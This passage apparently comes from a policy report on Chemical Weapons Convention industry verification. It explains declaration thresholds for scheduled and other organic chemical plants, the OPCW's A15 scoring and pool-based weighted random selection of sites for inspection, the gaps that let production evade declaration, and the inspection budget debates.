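These differences in concentration limits also make trade figures inconsistent. When an exporting country counts a shipment of a mixture and the importing country does not, their totals disagree, and the Technical Secretariat has to ask both countries why. The OPCW's handbook describes these mismatches as a long-standing problem and lists differing limits among the causes.

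A company cannot avoid the rules by diluting its stock. The handbook counts dilution as processing, so a plant that dilutes two tonnes of pure thiodiglycol has processed two tonnes of it. British guidance on Schedule 3 production similarly uses the highest concentration "at any point in the operation".

### Chemicals made and used within one process

Many plants make a scheduled chemical and use it immediately, without storing it. Phosgene is a typical example, because feeding a poisonous gas straight into the next reaction is much safer than storing it. The handbook calls this captive use, and it counts toward the declaration threshold. Otherwise, a plant could make thousands of tonnes of phosgene a year without declaring any, and a company could avoid a declaration by removing its storage tank.

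In 2004 the Conference decided that captive use counts as production of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals. The rule covers intermediates, by-products and waste products that are stable enough to isolate, even if the plant does not isolate them in normal operation. Since no one weighs these chemicals, the company may calculate the amount from the chemistry of the process.

Transient intermediates do not count toward the thresholds. NACWC's guidelines describe them as intermediates that no one could isolate even by stopping the process and taking the equipment apart. The test is whether a weapon maker could obtain the chemical, regardless of what the company intends to do with it.

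A site that destroys a Schedule 2 chemical in its waste system must declare this as consumption if the amount exceeds the threshold. Recycled chemicals are harder to count, because the same kilogram may pass through a process hundreds of times. For a continuous process, the company adds the amount in the vessels and pipes to the amount it put in during the year to replace losses. With 700 kg of a Schedule 2B chemical in the loop and 400 kg of top-ups, the total is 1.1 tonnes and the site must be declared. For a batch process, the company adds up every charge, so a modest stock can exceed the threshold quickly. The handbook describes recycling above the thresholds as very rare.

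### Splitting production to stay below the line

Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just under it. The simplest method is to make 990 kg of thiodiglycol instead of 1,010. A company can also divide production between two sites or, in countries that count by plant, between two buildings on the same site. It can repeat the same small amount every year, because the three-year test applies the threshold to each year separately. A plant that makes 0.9 tonnes a year for ten years produces nine tonnes without having to declare any of it. Capacity does not trigger a declaration either, so a multipurpose plant that could make 500 tonnes of a precursor is not declarable if it made 0.9.

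By molecular weight, 0.9 tonnes of thiodiglycol is enough to make more than a tonne of sulfur mustard, which exceeds a whole country's limit for Schedule 1 chemicals. A few sites just below the declaration threshold could supply a small arsenal.

The ban itself has no threshold. Under the general purpose criterion, ten kilograms of thiodiglycol intended for mustard gas is a chemical weapon, whether or not anyone had to declare it. Some other rules also apply regardless of quantity. A country must declare every site that has made a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical for weapons since 1946, with no minimum weight or concentration. A challenge inspection can take place at "any facility or location", declared or not.

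The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a country to declare any "chemical weapons production facility" and then destroy or convert it. Article II, in the copy that NACWC publishes, excludes facilities that can synthesise less than one tonne from this definition. A workshop that can make only 100 kg of sarin is therefore excluded, but making that sarin for a weapon still breaks the Convention's ban on chemical weapons.

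The reply is much weaker on the worry about detection. A ban without a threshold makes small-scale production illegal but doesn't help inspectors find it, and no State Party has ever requested a challenge inspection. Splitting production is also lawful as long as the chemical has a peaceful use, so a company that splits production to avoid inspectors breaks no rule that an inspector could enforce.

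National Authorities can close some of the gap, since the thresholds limit only what a country must report, not what it may collect. Britain has no minimum quantity for its national data, and India also requires Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 facilities below the thresholds to file. An official who sees four sites under the same owner, each at 0.9 tonnes, can ask why. This helps against a company that is hiding something from its government, but not against a government that is breaking the treaty, because the OPCW receives only national totals for these small amounts, without the names of the sites.

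Several countries report nothing when a previously declared site falls below the threshold, so the Technical Secretariat cannot tell whether the site made less that year or the country forgot to declare it. The OPCW strongly recommends that countries send a list of such sites, but no rule requires it.

A site below every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 threshold may still be on the OPCW's list because it makes ordinary organic chemicals, which have their own threshold. Multipurpose plants that could make a precursor usually make these chemicals too, often in much larger amounts.

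## Declaring plants that make unlisted organic chemicals

In the late 1980s, several governments ran trial inspections at chemical plants to see how the future treaty might work. Inspectors found multipurpose plants and makers of organophosphorus pesticides (close chemical relatives of nerve agents) that produced nothing on the planned Schedules but could easily have switched to making scheduled chemicals. Mathews (2008) told an OPCW review conference, in *Other Chemical Production Facilities Inspections*, that negotiators had learned of a "verification gap" by 1990 from these trials and the discoveries in Iraq. They filled it with the OCPF category, which his slides equate with "CW-capable", meaning capable of making chemical weapons.

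The rule, in Part IX of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, depends on how many tonnes a site made in the previous calendar year, not on what it could make.

### The two thresholds

A site goes on the list if it makes more than 200 tonnes of discrete organic chemicals (DOCs) in total, or if any one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical. Only unscheduled chemicals "produced by synthesis" count.

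The definition of a DOC covers every carbon compound except a few named groups. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) give acetone, propylene glycol and synthetic ethanol as examples, along with potassium cyanide, which most chemists would call inorganic. Polymers do not count, since a mixture of chains of different lengths is not a "discrete" chemical.

The lower threshold for PSF chemicals reflects the chemistry of the classic agents. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and sulfur mustard contains sulfur. The three elements are a crude filter, because the nitrogen mustards and BZ contain none of them, and sodium xylenesulfonate, an ingredient of liquid detergents, is a PSF chemical.

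Inspectors may visit any site above the 200-tonne total. Part IX also opens a site to inspection if one of its plants made more than 200 tonnes of a PSF chemical, but this makes no difference in practice, because PSF chemicals count toward the site's total on the OPCW's form, *Declaration of "Other Chemical Production Facilities"* (2013). The sites that countries must declare but inspectors cannot routinely visit are therefore the small PSF producers, such as a plant that made 150 tonnes of an organophosphorus insecticide and nothing else. Inspectors can visit a site that made 201 tonnes of acetone, although its chemistry is much further from a weapon maker's.

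### Output as a stand-in for capability

The OPCW describes other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) as facilities that "may be capable of manufacturing chemical weapons-related materials". India's National Authority for Chemical Weapons Convention explains to companies in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that such plants are declared because they "can easily be misused". However, the declaration rules can exclude some sites that could make such materials and include others that, in practice, could not.

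| Site and its activity in the previous year | On the list? | Open to routine inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Multipurpose plant with corrosion-resistant reactors, idle all year | No | No |
| The same plant, 190 tonnes of ordinary DOCs for various customers | No | No |
| Drug plant, 2 tonnes of a powerful opioid | No | No |
| Insecticide plant, 150 tonnes of one PSF chemical | Yes | No |
| Urea plant with a single continuous line, 500,000 tonnes | Yes | Yes |

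According to Mathews, the negotiators could not agree on how to compare the risk from a small laboratory making one gram of sarin a year with the risk from a pesticide plant that made thousands of tonnes of lawful product but could readily make sarin. They left the judgment to the Technical Secretariat, which would learn from its inspections.

Output is a practical trigger for declaration because a company already knows how much it made, officials who read the same records will reach the same total, and an inspector can check it. Capability is a matter of engineering opinion because it depends on the reactors, ventilation, waste treatment and staff, and almost any chemical plant could make something dangerous if its owner spent enough on it. A government asked to list its "capable" plants could defend a very short list or a very long one.

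But thresholds based on output miss the plants that worry arms controllers most. A firm that makes many products to order may have several empty reactors, which are the ones it could most easily put to another use. In 2015 a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that highly flexible plants, which can switch to making scheduled chemicals, are more relevant to the Convention than other OCPFs. Its report, OPCW's *Verification* (2015), also drew attention to highly active pharmaceutical ingredients, such as the opioids used in anaesthesia and the toxins used against cancer. These drugs are so potent that patients need very little, so companies make them in small amounts, but their potency also makes them possible weapons. The group wanted further study of whether the thresholds suit such chemicals.

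The rule's timing also leaves gaps. An OCPF drops off the list after a single year below the threshold, and countries do not report plans for OCPFs. If a new plant starts up in January 2026 and makes 5,000 tonnes that year, its country need not list it until the end of March 2027, when it may have been running for almost fifteen months.

The list also includes many plants that nobody suspects. The 2015 group proposed exempting makers of methanol, urea, formaldehyde, soap, food and drink, and the petrol additive MTBE. A site that later added a product outside the exemption would have to declare. The exemption would free time for more relevant plants. A methanol plant, for example, is built to run one reaction at high pressure for years, so it is poorly suited to making a nerve agent. But like the threshold, the exemption would depend on what a site makes rather than what it could make.

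### Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives

Part IX already has one exemption of this sort, for plant sites that "exclusively produced explosives or hydrocarbons". Hydrocarbons contain only carbon and hydrogen, so the exemption keeps most oil refineries off the list. It matters a lot whether the exemption covers the site or the chemicals.

The UK government applies the word "exclusively" to the whole site. A refinery that makes 300,000 tonnes of toluene and cyclohexane, and no other DOCs, declares nothing. If the owner adds a unit that makes 10 tonnes of acetone, the site no longer makes only hydrocarbons, and all 300,010 tonnes count. The Indian authority, by contrast, tells companies that hydrocarbons, polymers and explosives "are exempted from the declaration", without the word "exclusively". A company that relied on that sentence would count only the acetone and would not declare.

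The treaty's wording favors the British reading because it exempts "plant sites", not chemicals. The result looks odd, since 10 tonnes of acetone would be far below the threshold anywhere else. But it makes some sense, because there is less reason to ignore a site that has equipment for other chemistry.

Taken literally, though, "exclusively" would exempt hardly any refineries, because most also recover sulfur from crude oil. The British test avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the site makes other DOCs.

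### Whether fermentation is synthesis

The words "produced by synthesis" have caused a longer argument, over whether they cover chemicals made biologically. British companies declare ethanol made from ethylene and water but not the same molecule made by yeast from sugar, because the UK government does not count anything made biologically as a DOC. Other countries decide differently, so some types of plant are declared in one country but not in another.

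The legal texts do not settle whether fermentation counts as synthesis under Part IX. Production means formation through a chemical reaction, and for scheduled chemicals the agreed definition also includes reactions carried out by enzymes or living organisms. One argument for excluding fermentation is that this addition covers only scheduled chemicals, so the drafters must have meant something narrower for the rest. The argument for including it is that a reaction inside a yeast cell is still a chemical reaction, and Part IX does not specify how the synthesis must happen.

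A working group that Mathews chaired took the second view in OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014). It held that "synthesis" should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance, a reading the Scientific Advisory Board had already endorsed in 2012. The group was mainly concerned that industry was changing. It cited a forecast that biological processes would account for about a tenth of chemical production by 2020, and many plants already combined biological and chemical steps. If fermentation does not count, a large plant that switches to it from chemical processes drops off the list even though its products stay the same.

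A consistent rule would cover breweries and distilleries, so the working group suggested exemptions for plants such as those making alcoholic drinks or biofuels. It also advised the Technical Secretariat to study the more useful question of whether biological plants could be converted to make chemicals of concern. A fermenter holds microbes in warm water, and water destroys sarin and many of the chemicals used to make it. But the part of the plant that purifies the product may have solvents and ordinary reactors.

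Including fermentation plants with a 200-tonne threshold would do little about the biological danger the group described, which is the production of toxins that kill in microgram doses. A weapon maker would need only kilograms of them. The arguments for including these plants are that similar plants should be treated alike and that some biological plants have chemical equipment.

Governments were still discussing biological processes in informal consultations in 2024, twelve years after the board's endorsement. The treaty required a review conference to re-examine the OCPF rules in light of experience, but the thresholds have not changed since 1993.

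Mixtures raise a similar problem. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, governments eventually agreed on concentration limits. The OPCW group found no such limit for DOCs and concluded that countries should count them at any purity. The UK government counts a DOC in a mixture only if it makes up more than 5 percent. If a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of a liquid that is 4 percent DOC, the group would count 400 tonnes of DOC and the UK would count none.

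### What the declaration contains

For each site, the government fills in a one-page form. It lists the site's name, owner or operator, location, approximate number of DOC plants, and total output as under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or over 10,000 tonnes. For PSF chemicals, the form lists the number of plants in each of four output ranges and includes a yes-or-no question on whether the site made more than 200 tonnes of any one of them.

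The declaration gives the site's "main activities" only as product group codes, three-digit numbers for broad classes of goods. British companies go through 20 codes in a fixed order and use the first that accurately describes each main chemical or family of chemicals. Pesticides come first, and "other organic chemicals" comes near the end. If the final product is not a DOC, the code describes the last DOC made before it, so a plastics maker reports the raw material and not the plastic. The OPCW also uses these codes when it scores sites for inspection.

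A site might have three plants. Two together make 1,260 tonnes of solvents, and the third makes 180 tonnes of one organophosphorus insecticide and 60 tonnes of another. The OPCW would learn that the site makes pesticides and alcohols, that its three plants together produced between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes, and that one is a PSF plant with an output of 200 to 1,000 tonnes. The site would answer "no" to the yes-or-no question, since it made less than 200 tonnes of each insecticide.

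The form does not name the insecticide. A maker of a fluorine-containing fungicide with the same output would submit an identical form, although the fungicide's chemistry has much less in common with that of a nerve agent. The form has no field for the plant's equipment, production capacity, or reactions. It does not distinguish a continuous line that can make only one product from a row of batch reactors that could make a hundred, whereas Schedule 2 declarations do. The OCPF form therefore cannot identify multipurpose plants, even though the category exists largely because of them.

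### Proposals for fuller declarations

By 2008, inspectors had made more than 500 visits to OCPFs, and Mathews reported that some of the sites had not proved relevant to the Convention. He attributed this to how little countries declared about each site's main activities, and proposed that they also declare its production processes and whether its plants are dedicated or multipurpose.

His own table of processes shows how much this could help. For each of five common reactions, it lists the weapons that depend on it and its ordinary products. Chlorination is a step toward mustard, sarin and VX, but also toward polymers, dyes, drugs and solvents, so knowing which sites do it would rule out few of them. Phosphorylation, which attaches phosphorus groups, is a step toward tabun, sarin and VX, and its commercial products are mainly insecticides, flame retardants and oil additives. A site that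 declared phosphorylation in multipurpose plants would stand out from thousands of others.

Declarations could also cover equipment. Corrosion-resistant reactors, lined with glass or built from nickel alloys, would suggest that a plant could handle the chemistry of nerve agents. Quick-change piping, which lets workers reconnect the same vessels in a new order within hours, would suggest that it could switch products. Inspectors can see both features, so they could easily expose a false declaration during a visit, whereas a product group code is so broad that it is seldom clearly wrong.

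One objection to adding a few questions about equipment is the extra work. There are about ten times as many OCPFs as Schedule 2 sites, and some belong to small companies that have no treaty specialist. Governments already struggle with the present forms. In 2024, inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections across all categories, and after 108 of them they recommended that the country provide further information in its declarations. But the extra work would fall mainly in the first year, because reactors change much less often than output. British companies already receive the form with most of last year's answers filled in, and India has its companies complete its own form alongside the OPCW's.

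Secrecy is a more serious objection, because the treaty entitles any State Party to ask for the list, including each site's name, location, main activities and number of plants. A detailed equipment list could help a foreign competitor work out a process. It could also show a government with bad intentions which plants are easiest to convert to weapons production. Product names are most sensitive for companies that manufacture to order, since a client may want to keep a new drug in preparation secret. The worry is smaller for bulk products. The UK government tells companies that a DOC sold openly in bulk, from a plant of known capacity, needs no confidentiality marking.

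These objections are stronger against declaring product names and equipment inventories than against ticking a few boxes. Stating that a plant is multipurpose, or that it has corrosion-resistant reactors, reveals little that a salesman or neighbor would not already know. The harder problem is writing questions that distinguish between plants. If nearly every specialty chemical company ticks "corrosion-resistant", the OPCW will learn almost nothing from that answer alone, so the answers would be useful only in combination.

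Companies would also know that certain answers make a visit more likely. A company could describe a multipurpose plant as dedicated because it made only one product that year, so the definition would have to rule this out.

Governments might not need to amend the treaty to make such a change. Part IX requires them to declare "main activities" but doesn't define the term. The form also has a line for attaching extra information about a site, so a country could volunteer the information now. Mathews suggested changing the format first and considering changes to the treaty's text later.

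For product groups that seem less relevant, the 2015 working group wanted the Technical Secretariat to supplement declarations with information from other credible sources before deciding whether a visit was worthwhile. It also recommended regularly using open sources to help countries find plants they had failed to declare, and visiting National Authorities to review how they collect data. Under Part IX, the Secretariat may help a country compile its list only if the country asks.

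### How many sites countries declare

At the end of 2024, countries had 4,617 declarable OCPFs, and 4,441 of them were open to inspection, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). The other 176 are presumably the small PSF producers.

| Category | Declarable sites | Open to inspection | Countries with declarable sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 24 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 37 |
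| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 35 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 80 |

Eighty countries declare at least one site in any category, and all of them have at least one OCPF. The other 113 States Parties declare no sites. Without the OCPF category, inspectors would have Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 sites to visit in fewer than half of the 80. The sites are unevenly spread among these countries. India's 2019 list equals about an eighth of the current world total.

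The number of inspectable sites has barely changed since 2007, although the world's chemical industry has grown a great deal. *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, by Sengupta and Hassan, gives a figure of more than 4,560 at the end of that year, slightly above today's. Larger plants replacing smaller ones could account for some of this, and so could the growth of fermentation in countries that do not count it.

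The total is less than half of what the Office of Technology Assessment expected in 1993 for the United States alone, which is harder to explain. The exclusion of polymers removes many plants, the estimate may have been too high, and some sites may not have been declared.

Countries updated the entries for 99.5 percent of declarable OCPFs in 2024. A site wrongly declared open to inspection is discovered only when someone visits. Inspectors found three such OCPFs that year. Inspections don't reveal sites that a country has wrongly left off its list, because the OPCW can choose only among the sites it knows about. It inspected 137 of those in 2024, or about one in 32.

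## How sites are chosen for inspection by weighted random selection

Part IX of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the Technical Secretariat to choose OCPFs for inspection at random, weighted by three factors: equitable geographical distribution of inspections, the Secretariat's information about each site's characteristics and activities, and proposals by States Parties, on a basis that governments were to agree later.

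Part IX also limits each site to two inspections a year. For each country, it caps the combined yearly inspections of OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites at three plus 5 percent of the number of these sites the country declares, or at 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 sites can receive up to eight inspections a year, and a country with 340 or more can receive up to 20.

### An interim method

The OPCW began inspecting OCPFs in 2000. According to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015), a set of slides for diplomats, the draw before 2008 first picked a country, with the same chance for each regardless of how many sites it had, and then picked a site within that country. From 2008 the Technical Secretariat drew sites directly, with odds that depended on how many sites a country had and how relevant they appeared to be.

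The Director-General revised the method in OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), and the new version took effect in January 2012. Two ambassadors who had led consultations among governments wanted inspections to focus more on relevant sites without asking countries to declare anything more. The Technical Secretariat therefore had to improve its selection of sites using the same one-page form.

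The 2011 method leaves out proposals by States Parties because governments had not agreed on how to handle them. For that reason, the Director-General adopted it only as an interim measure, and it was still interim in 2023. Proposals could add information missing from declarations, such as an intelligence service's report of odd purchases by a chemical company. But a government could also use them to send inspectors to a rival's factories for political or commercial reasons. Without proposals, a government's suspicions do not change the odds of a routine inspection.

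### Scoring a site

The Technical Secretariat estimates how relevant each OCPF is to the Convention by calculating its A15 score:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

- N is the number of plants on the site that make DOCs, including PSF plants.
- M is 3 if the site makes between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and 1 if it makes less or more.
- G depends on the product group codes in the declaration. It is 7 for pesticides, medicines and a group that includes organosulfur compounds. It is 3 for plastics and several other groups, and 1 for products such as hydrocarbons, alcohols, fertilizers, soaps and dyes.
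- P is 7 if the site has at least one PSF plant, and 1 otherwise.
- A is 1 if the site has had no inspection in the previous ten years. Otherwise it is the number of years since the last inspection, divided by ten.

The 2011 revision changed only G. The Technical Secretariat re-sorted the product groups using what inspectors had found at sites. The OPCW does not explain the other values, but the reasons are fairly easy to guess. A site with many plants can do more kinds of chemistry, and a site that makes more than 10,000 tonnes is likely to run large continuous lines that are hard to convert.

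The table gives scores for some hypothetical sites that inspectors have never visited.

| Site | N | M | G | P | A15 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide works, four plants, at least one PSF plant, 5,000 tonnes | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1,176 |
| The same works with an output of 15,000 tonnes | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 392 |
| The same works at 5,000 tonnes, if the company counts its buildings as one plant | 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 147 |
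| Ten plants making alcohols in bulk, 500,000 tonnes | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Drug ingredient maker, one multipurpose plant, no PSF chemicals, 500 tonnes | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Methanol works, one plant, 1 million tonnes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores at the top and bottom of the table make sense, since a four-plant pesticide works deserves more attention than a methanol works. The middle of the table is less convincing. The drug ingredient maker has the kind of flexible plant that the OCPF category exists to cover, yet it scores less than a quarter as much as the bulk alcohol complex. The formula has no term for flexibility because the declarations don't cover it. The number of plants is a rough substitute that works badly for a small firm with a single versatile building.

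The score also depends on how companies count their plants. In the table, the same pesticide works scores eight times as high when its company counts it as four plants instead of one. At 10,000 tonnes, a small increase in output also cuts the score by two-thirds.

### Four pools

The score affects the draw mainly by determining which pool a site goes into. The Technical Secretariat ranks each country's uninspected sites by score and divides them into thirds. The highest-scoring third goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the lowest into pool C. Sites with the same score stay in the same pool. Already inspected sites go into pool D. The Technical Secretariat then merges all countries' A pools into one, and does the same for B, C and D.

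The OPCW sets aside some of the year's inspections for repeat visits, which come from pool D. It takes 85 percent of the rest from pool A, 10 percent from pool B and 5 percent from pool C. The OPCW describes this split as a balance between targeting and deterrence, since even the least relevant site has some chance of a visit. The 2015 plan had 169 OCPF inspections, of which 34 were repeat visits. The other 135 were first visits, about 115 of them from pool A.

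The thirds are calculated separately for each country. If a country has three unvisited sites, with scores of 1, 3 and 9, the site with 9 goes into pool A. In a country with many pesticide and drug makers, a site with a score of 147 might go into pool B or C, where its chance of a visit could be much lower. This spreads pool A over many countries, but it also puts sites of little relevance in the pool. In 2022, 14 percent of the sites in pool A scored below 10.

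Because of rounding, a country's only unvisited site goes into pool B, however high its score. The method rounds a third of the sites to the nearest whole number for pool A, which gives zero for a single site, and up for pool B, which gives one.

Pool D also holds some sites that have never had an OCPF inspection. For example, the Technical Secretariat treats a mixed site as inspected if it has already had an inspection for its Schedule 2 chemicals, to reduce the chance of a second visit under different rules.

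### From country points to the odds for one site

Within each pool, the method first gives every country two sets of points. A country's geographical points equal one plus half the square root of the number of sites it has in that pool. A country with four sites gets 2 points and a country with 100 sites gets 6, so points rise much more slowly than the number of sites.

Technical points use the same formula, but with the sum of the sites' A15 scores instead of the number of sites. The country's chance in a single draw is the average of its share of all geographical points and its share of all technical points. Suppose a pool contains only two countries and every site scores 100.

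| | Country with 4 sites | Country with 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical points | 2 | 6 |
| Share of geographical points | 25% | 75% |
| Technical points | 11 | 51 |
| Share of technical points | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| Country's chance in one draw | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Each site's chance in one draw | 5.3% | 0.8% |

The small country has under 4 percent of the sites but more than a fifth of the total chance of selection. Each of its sites is nearly seven times as likely to be selected as a site in the large country, although all the sites have the same score.

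The method divides the country's geographical share equally among its sites and its technical share in proportion to their scores. A site's chance is the average of the two results. Suppose the scores in the larger country still add up to 10,000, but one site there scores 1,176 and another scores 1. Their chances in a single draw would be about 5.2 percent and 0.4 percent. The first site's score is more than a thousand times higher, but its chance is only about 14 times higher because both sites get the same geographical portion.

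Differences between countries can outweigh a site's score. If one country had a single site in pool A, with a score of 3, and the only other country had 300 sites there, each with a score of 100, the first country's site would be about 25 times as likely to be selected as any one of the 300.

The Technical Secretariat runs the draw once a year on a computer, after several rounds of simulation and corrections to the data. It drew the sites for 2022 from the declarations it held on 5 November 2021, which mostly described production in 2020. A site inspected late in 2022 could therefore have been selected because of what it made almost two years earlier. A country that declares late may have sites missing from the draw.

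### How well the method targets relevant sites

The Technical Secretariat reports every year on how the method performs, and it treats a score of 100 or more as high relevance. For the 2022 plan, OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) found that high-relevance sites made up 22 percent of all inspectable OCPFs and 40 percent of the planned inspections. A high-relevance site was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be selected as a lower-scoring one.

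Earlier reports give similar results and also show how many of the 79 countries with inspectable sites received at least one inspection in any category. The 2019 figures, from OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020), cover actual inspections. The 2021 figures, from OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022), cover planned inspections because the pandemic prevented most visits.

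| Year | High-scoring sites as a share of all inspectable OCPFs | High-scoring sites as a share of OCPF inspections | Countries with at least one inspection, out of 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16% | 31% | 41 |
| 2021 | 22% | 37% | 44 |
| 2022 | 22% | 40% | 42 |

The 2022 figures come from a list of 162 OCPF inspections, although that year's budget paid for only 110. The Technical Secretariat used 162, the number in the previous year's budget, because it thought 110 would not fairly represent the method. A list of 110 would probably have covered fewer countries.

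In 2011 the OPCW expected 54 percent of OCPF inspections to go to sites with scores of 100 or more, and all three years also fell short of that forecast. One reason may be that each visit moves a site into pool D, so fewer unvisited high-scoring sites remain.

Most of the targeting comes from the division into pools. In 2022 the median score was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, and about 70 percent of all inspections came from pool A. Within a pool, the score made little difference. The pool A figures for 2022 are the clearest evidence:

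| A15 score | Share of inspectable sites in pool A | Share of planned inspections from pool A |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to 99 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 37% | 42% |

High-scoring sites were selected slightly more often than chance would predict, and the least relevant sites much more often. The reports do not explain this, but the country points are probably the cause. Most low-scoring sites in pool A are in countries with few unvisited sites of any kind, and the square root gives each site in such a country much higher odds. The country cap also favors low-scoring sites, because countries with many high-scoring sites are most likely to reach it.

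The Technical Secretariat has come to assess the method more favorably, though the evidence has changed little. In its report on 2019, it concluded that the method "partially achieves" its goals and recommended changing the probability calculation to favor the most relevant sites within each pool. In its reports on 2021 and 2022, it again found that the score has little effect within pools, but it concluded that the method achieves its goals and dropped the recommendation.

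A better formula would be easy to write. It could rank all the world's unvisited sites together instead of country by country, or give the technical share more weight than the geographical one. Either change would send more inspectors to the pesticide and drug industries of a few large countries and fewer to other countries. The obstacle is that governments disagree about how much of this shift they would accept.

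### Fairness between countries

In October 2011 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted guidelines with competing goals. They give priority to sites that have never been inspected. They also call for inspections each year in at least 50 percent, and if possible 60 percent, of the countries with inspectable sites. No country should go more than about eight years without an inspection. The method has met the 50 percent goal in each of the reports above, but not the 60 percent goal.

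These aims are getting harder to combine. By 2022, three-quarters of the 79 countries had few or no unvisited OCPFs left, and another 15 were a few years from that point. After that, the OPCW expected only four or five countries to still have many unvisited sites. Four countries had between 50 and 350 unvisited sites in each of pools A, B and C.

At that point, giving priority to unvisited sites would direct nearly all first visits to the same few countries, where the cap would block most of them. Five countries together can receive at most 100 OCPF and Schedule 3 inspections a year, but the OPCW planned 135 first visits to OCPFs alone in 2015. The remaining inspections would have to be repeat visits in other countries, many to sites with low scores.

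The cap already affects where inspections take place. When a country reaches it, inspections move to the next sites drawn in other countries. In the OPCW's figures for 2022, each country's number of inspectable sites had a correlation of 0.98 with its number of selected sites, and 0.89 with its number of planned inspections after the cap.

Asian countries had 59 percent of inspectable OCPFs that year and 51 percent of the planned inspections. Eastern Europe had 4 percent of the sites and 8 percent of the inspections, and Latin America and the Caribbean had 5 and 8 percent. The group of Western European and other states had 31 percent of the sites and 32 percent of the inspections. Africa had 1 percent of each.

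Chance also produces large differences between countries with similar numbers of sites. In 2022, countries with 105 to 160 sites were due to receive anywhere from two to nine inspections.

There are good reasons to spread inspections across countries, even though a small country's soap or fertilizer plant is no more dangerous for being one of only a few there. The treaty requires an equitable geographical distribution. A government that wanted chemical weapons might well have a small chemical industry, and the score measures only what a plant could do, not what its government intends. Regular visits also give National Authorities practice at hosting inspectors. If the work of hosting inspections rose in proportion to the number of declared sites, countries that made honest and thorough declarations would bear the heaviest burden. Under the square root and the cap, a country that finds and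 declares another ten sites takes on very little extra work.

The cap is harder to defend than the square root because it protects the countries with the largest chemical industries, which can best afford to host inspectors, and gives the lowest coverage where there are the most plants.

### The odds of a visit, and whether they deter

The cap limits how likely a visit can be. The table assumes that a country receives its full quota every year, that all of it goes to sites with equal odds, and that one year's draw does not affect the next.

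| OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites declared | Most inspections in a year | Highest average chance per site in a year | Chance of at least one visit in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 89% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 57% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 18% |

For the country with 1,000 sites, a site's chance of being inspected within ten years rises only to 20 percent if inspectors never return to the same site. The actual chance is lower in many countries because the OPCW cannot afford to fill every quota. Worldwide, the average chance of inspection in 2024 was about 3 percent.

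A site's chance of inspection can be far from the average. Suppose inspectors have not visited any of a country's 1,000 sites, and its 20 inspections are split among the pools in the planned proportions. Seventeen would go to the 333 or so sites in pool A, giving each about a 5 percent chance of inspection a year. One would go to pool C, where each site's chance would be about 0.3 percent.

Inspectors who visit a site may also miss a hidden diversion. If they had a 50 percent chance of noticing it, a cheat facing a 2 percent yearly chance of a visit would have about a 10 percent chance of being caught in ten years. A company that wanted to divert a little precursor for profit might accept those odds.

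A government would have more to lose, since one discovery could expose a whole weapons program and lead to a challenge inspection. The chance of a routine inspection also grows with the number of plants it uses. If it used ten of its 1,000 declared sites, inspectors would have about an 18 percent chance of visiting at least one of them in a single year, the same as for one site over ten years.

Some features of the draw help a well-informed cheat. A company that has just been inspected moves into pool D with a low score, and in 2019 the OPCW further reduced the chance of an early return after some countries complained about frequent repeat visits. Only 16 of the 162 inspections on the 2022 list were repeats. A large country can also count its inspections, and after the twentieth it knows that no more OCPF or Schedule 3 inspections will come until January.

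A government could avoid the draw by using a site it never declared. Routine inspections therefore mainly deter the easiest way to make a weapon, which is to use a commercial plant that is already running. A government that gives up that option has to build or hide a plant elsewhere, which costs more and gives foreign intelligence services something to look for. Even a small chance of inspection may deter a government from misusing a declared plant, but nobody can measure how often it does.

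### How many inspections the OPCW can pay for

The States Parties set the number of industry inspections in the OPCW's budget. For several years before the pandemic the total was 241. In 2015 it covered 169 OCPFs, 42 Schedule 2 sites, 19 Schedule 3 sites and 11 Schedule 1 facilities. The pandemic stopped most travel, and inspectors visited 55 of the 169 planned OCPFs in 2020 and 38 of the 162 planned in 2021. By 2024 the total across all categories had recovered to 200.

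In November 2025 the Conference of the States Parties adopted a two-year budget, OPCW (2025), with 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Total spending was set at €82.9 million for 2026 and €82.0 million for 2027, including about €33 million and €34 million for verification. The 2027 amounts were provisional, and governments were to review them during 2026.

India objected to the lower figure for 2026. In *Agenda 10(e): Administrative and Financial Matters*, it argued that 241 inspections would fit within a budget that did not grow and would only restore the earlier level. At the Conference, India (2025) suggested using leftover funds from 2024 if money ran short in 2027. Britain also wanted the higher number and welcomed the planned return to 241 in its *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties*. Its ambassador repeated the point in March 2026 (Rampling,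 *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

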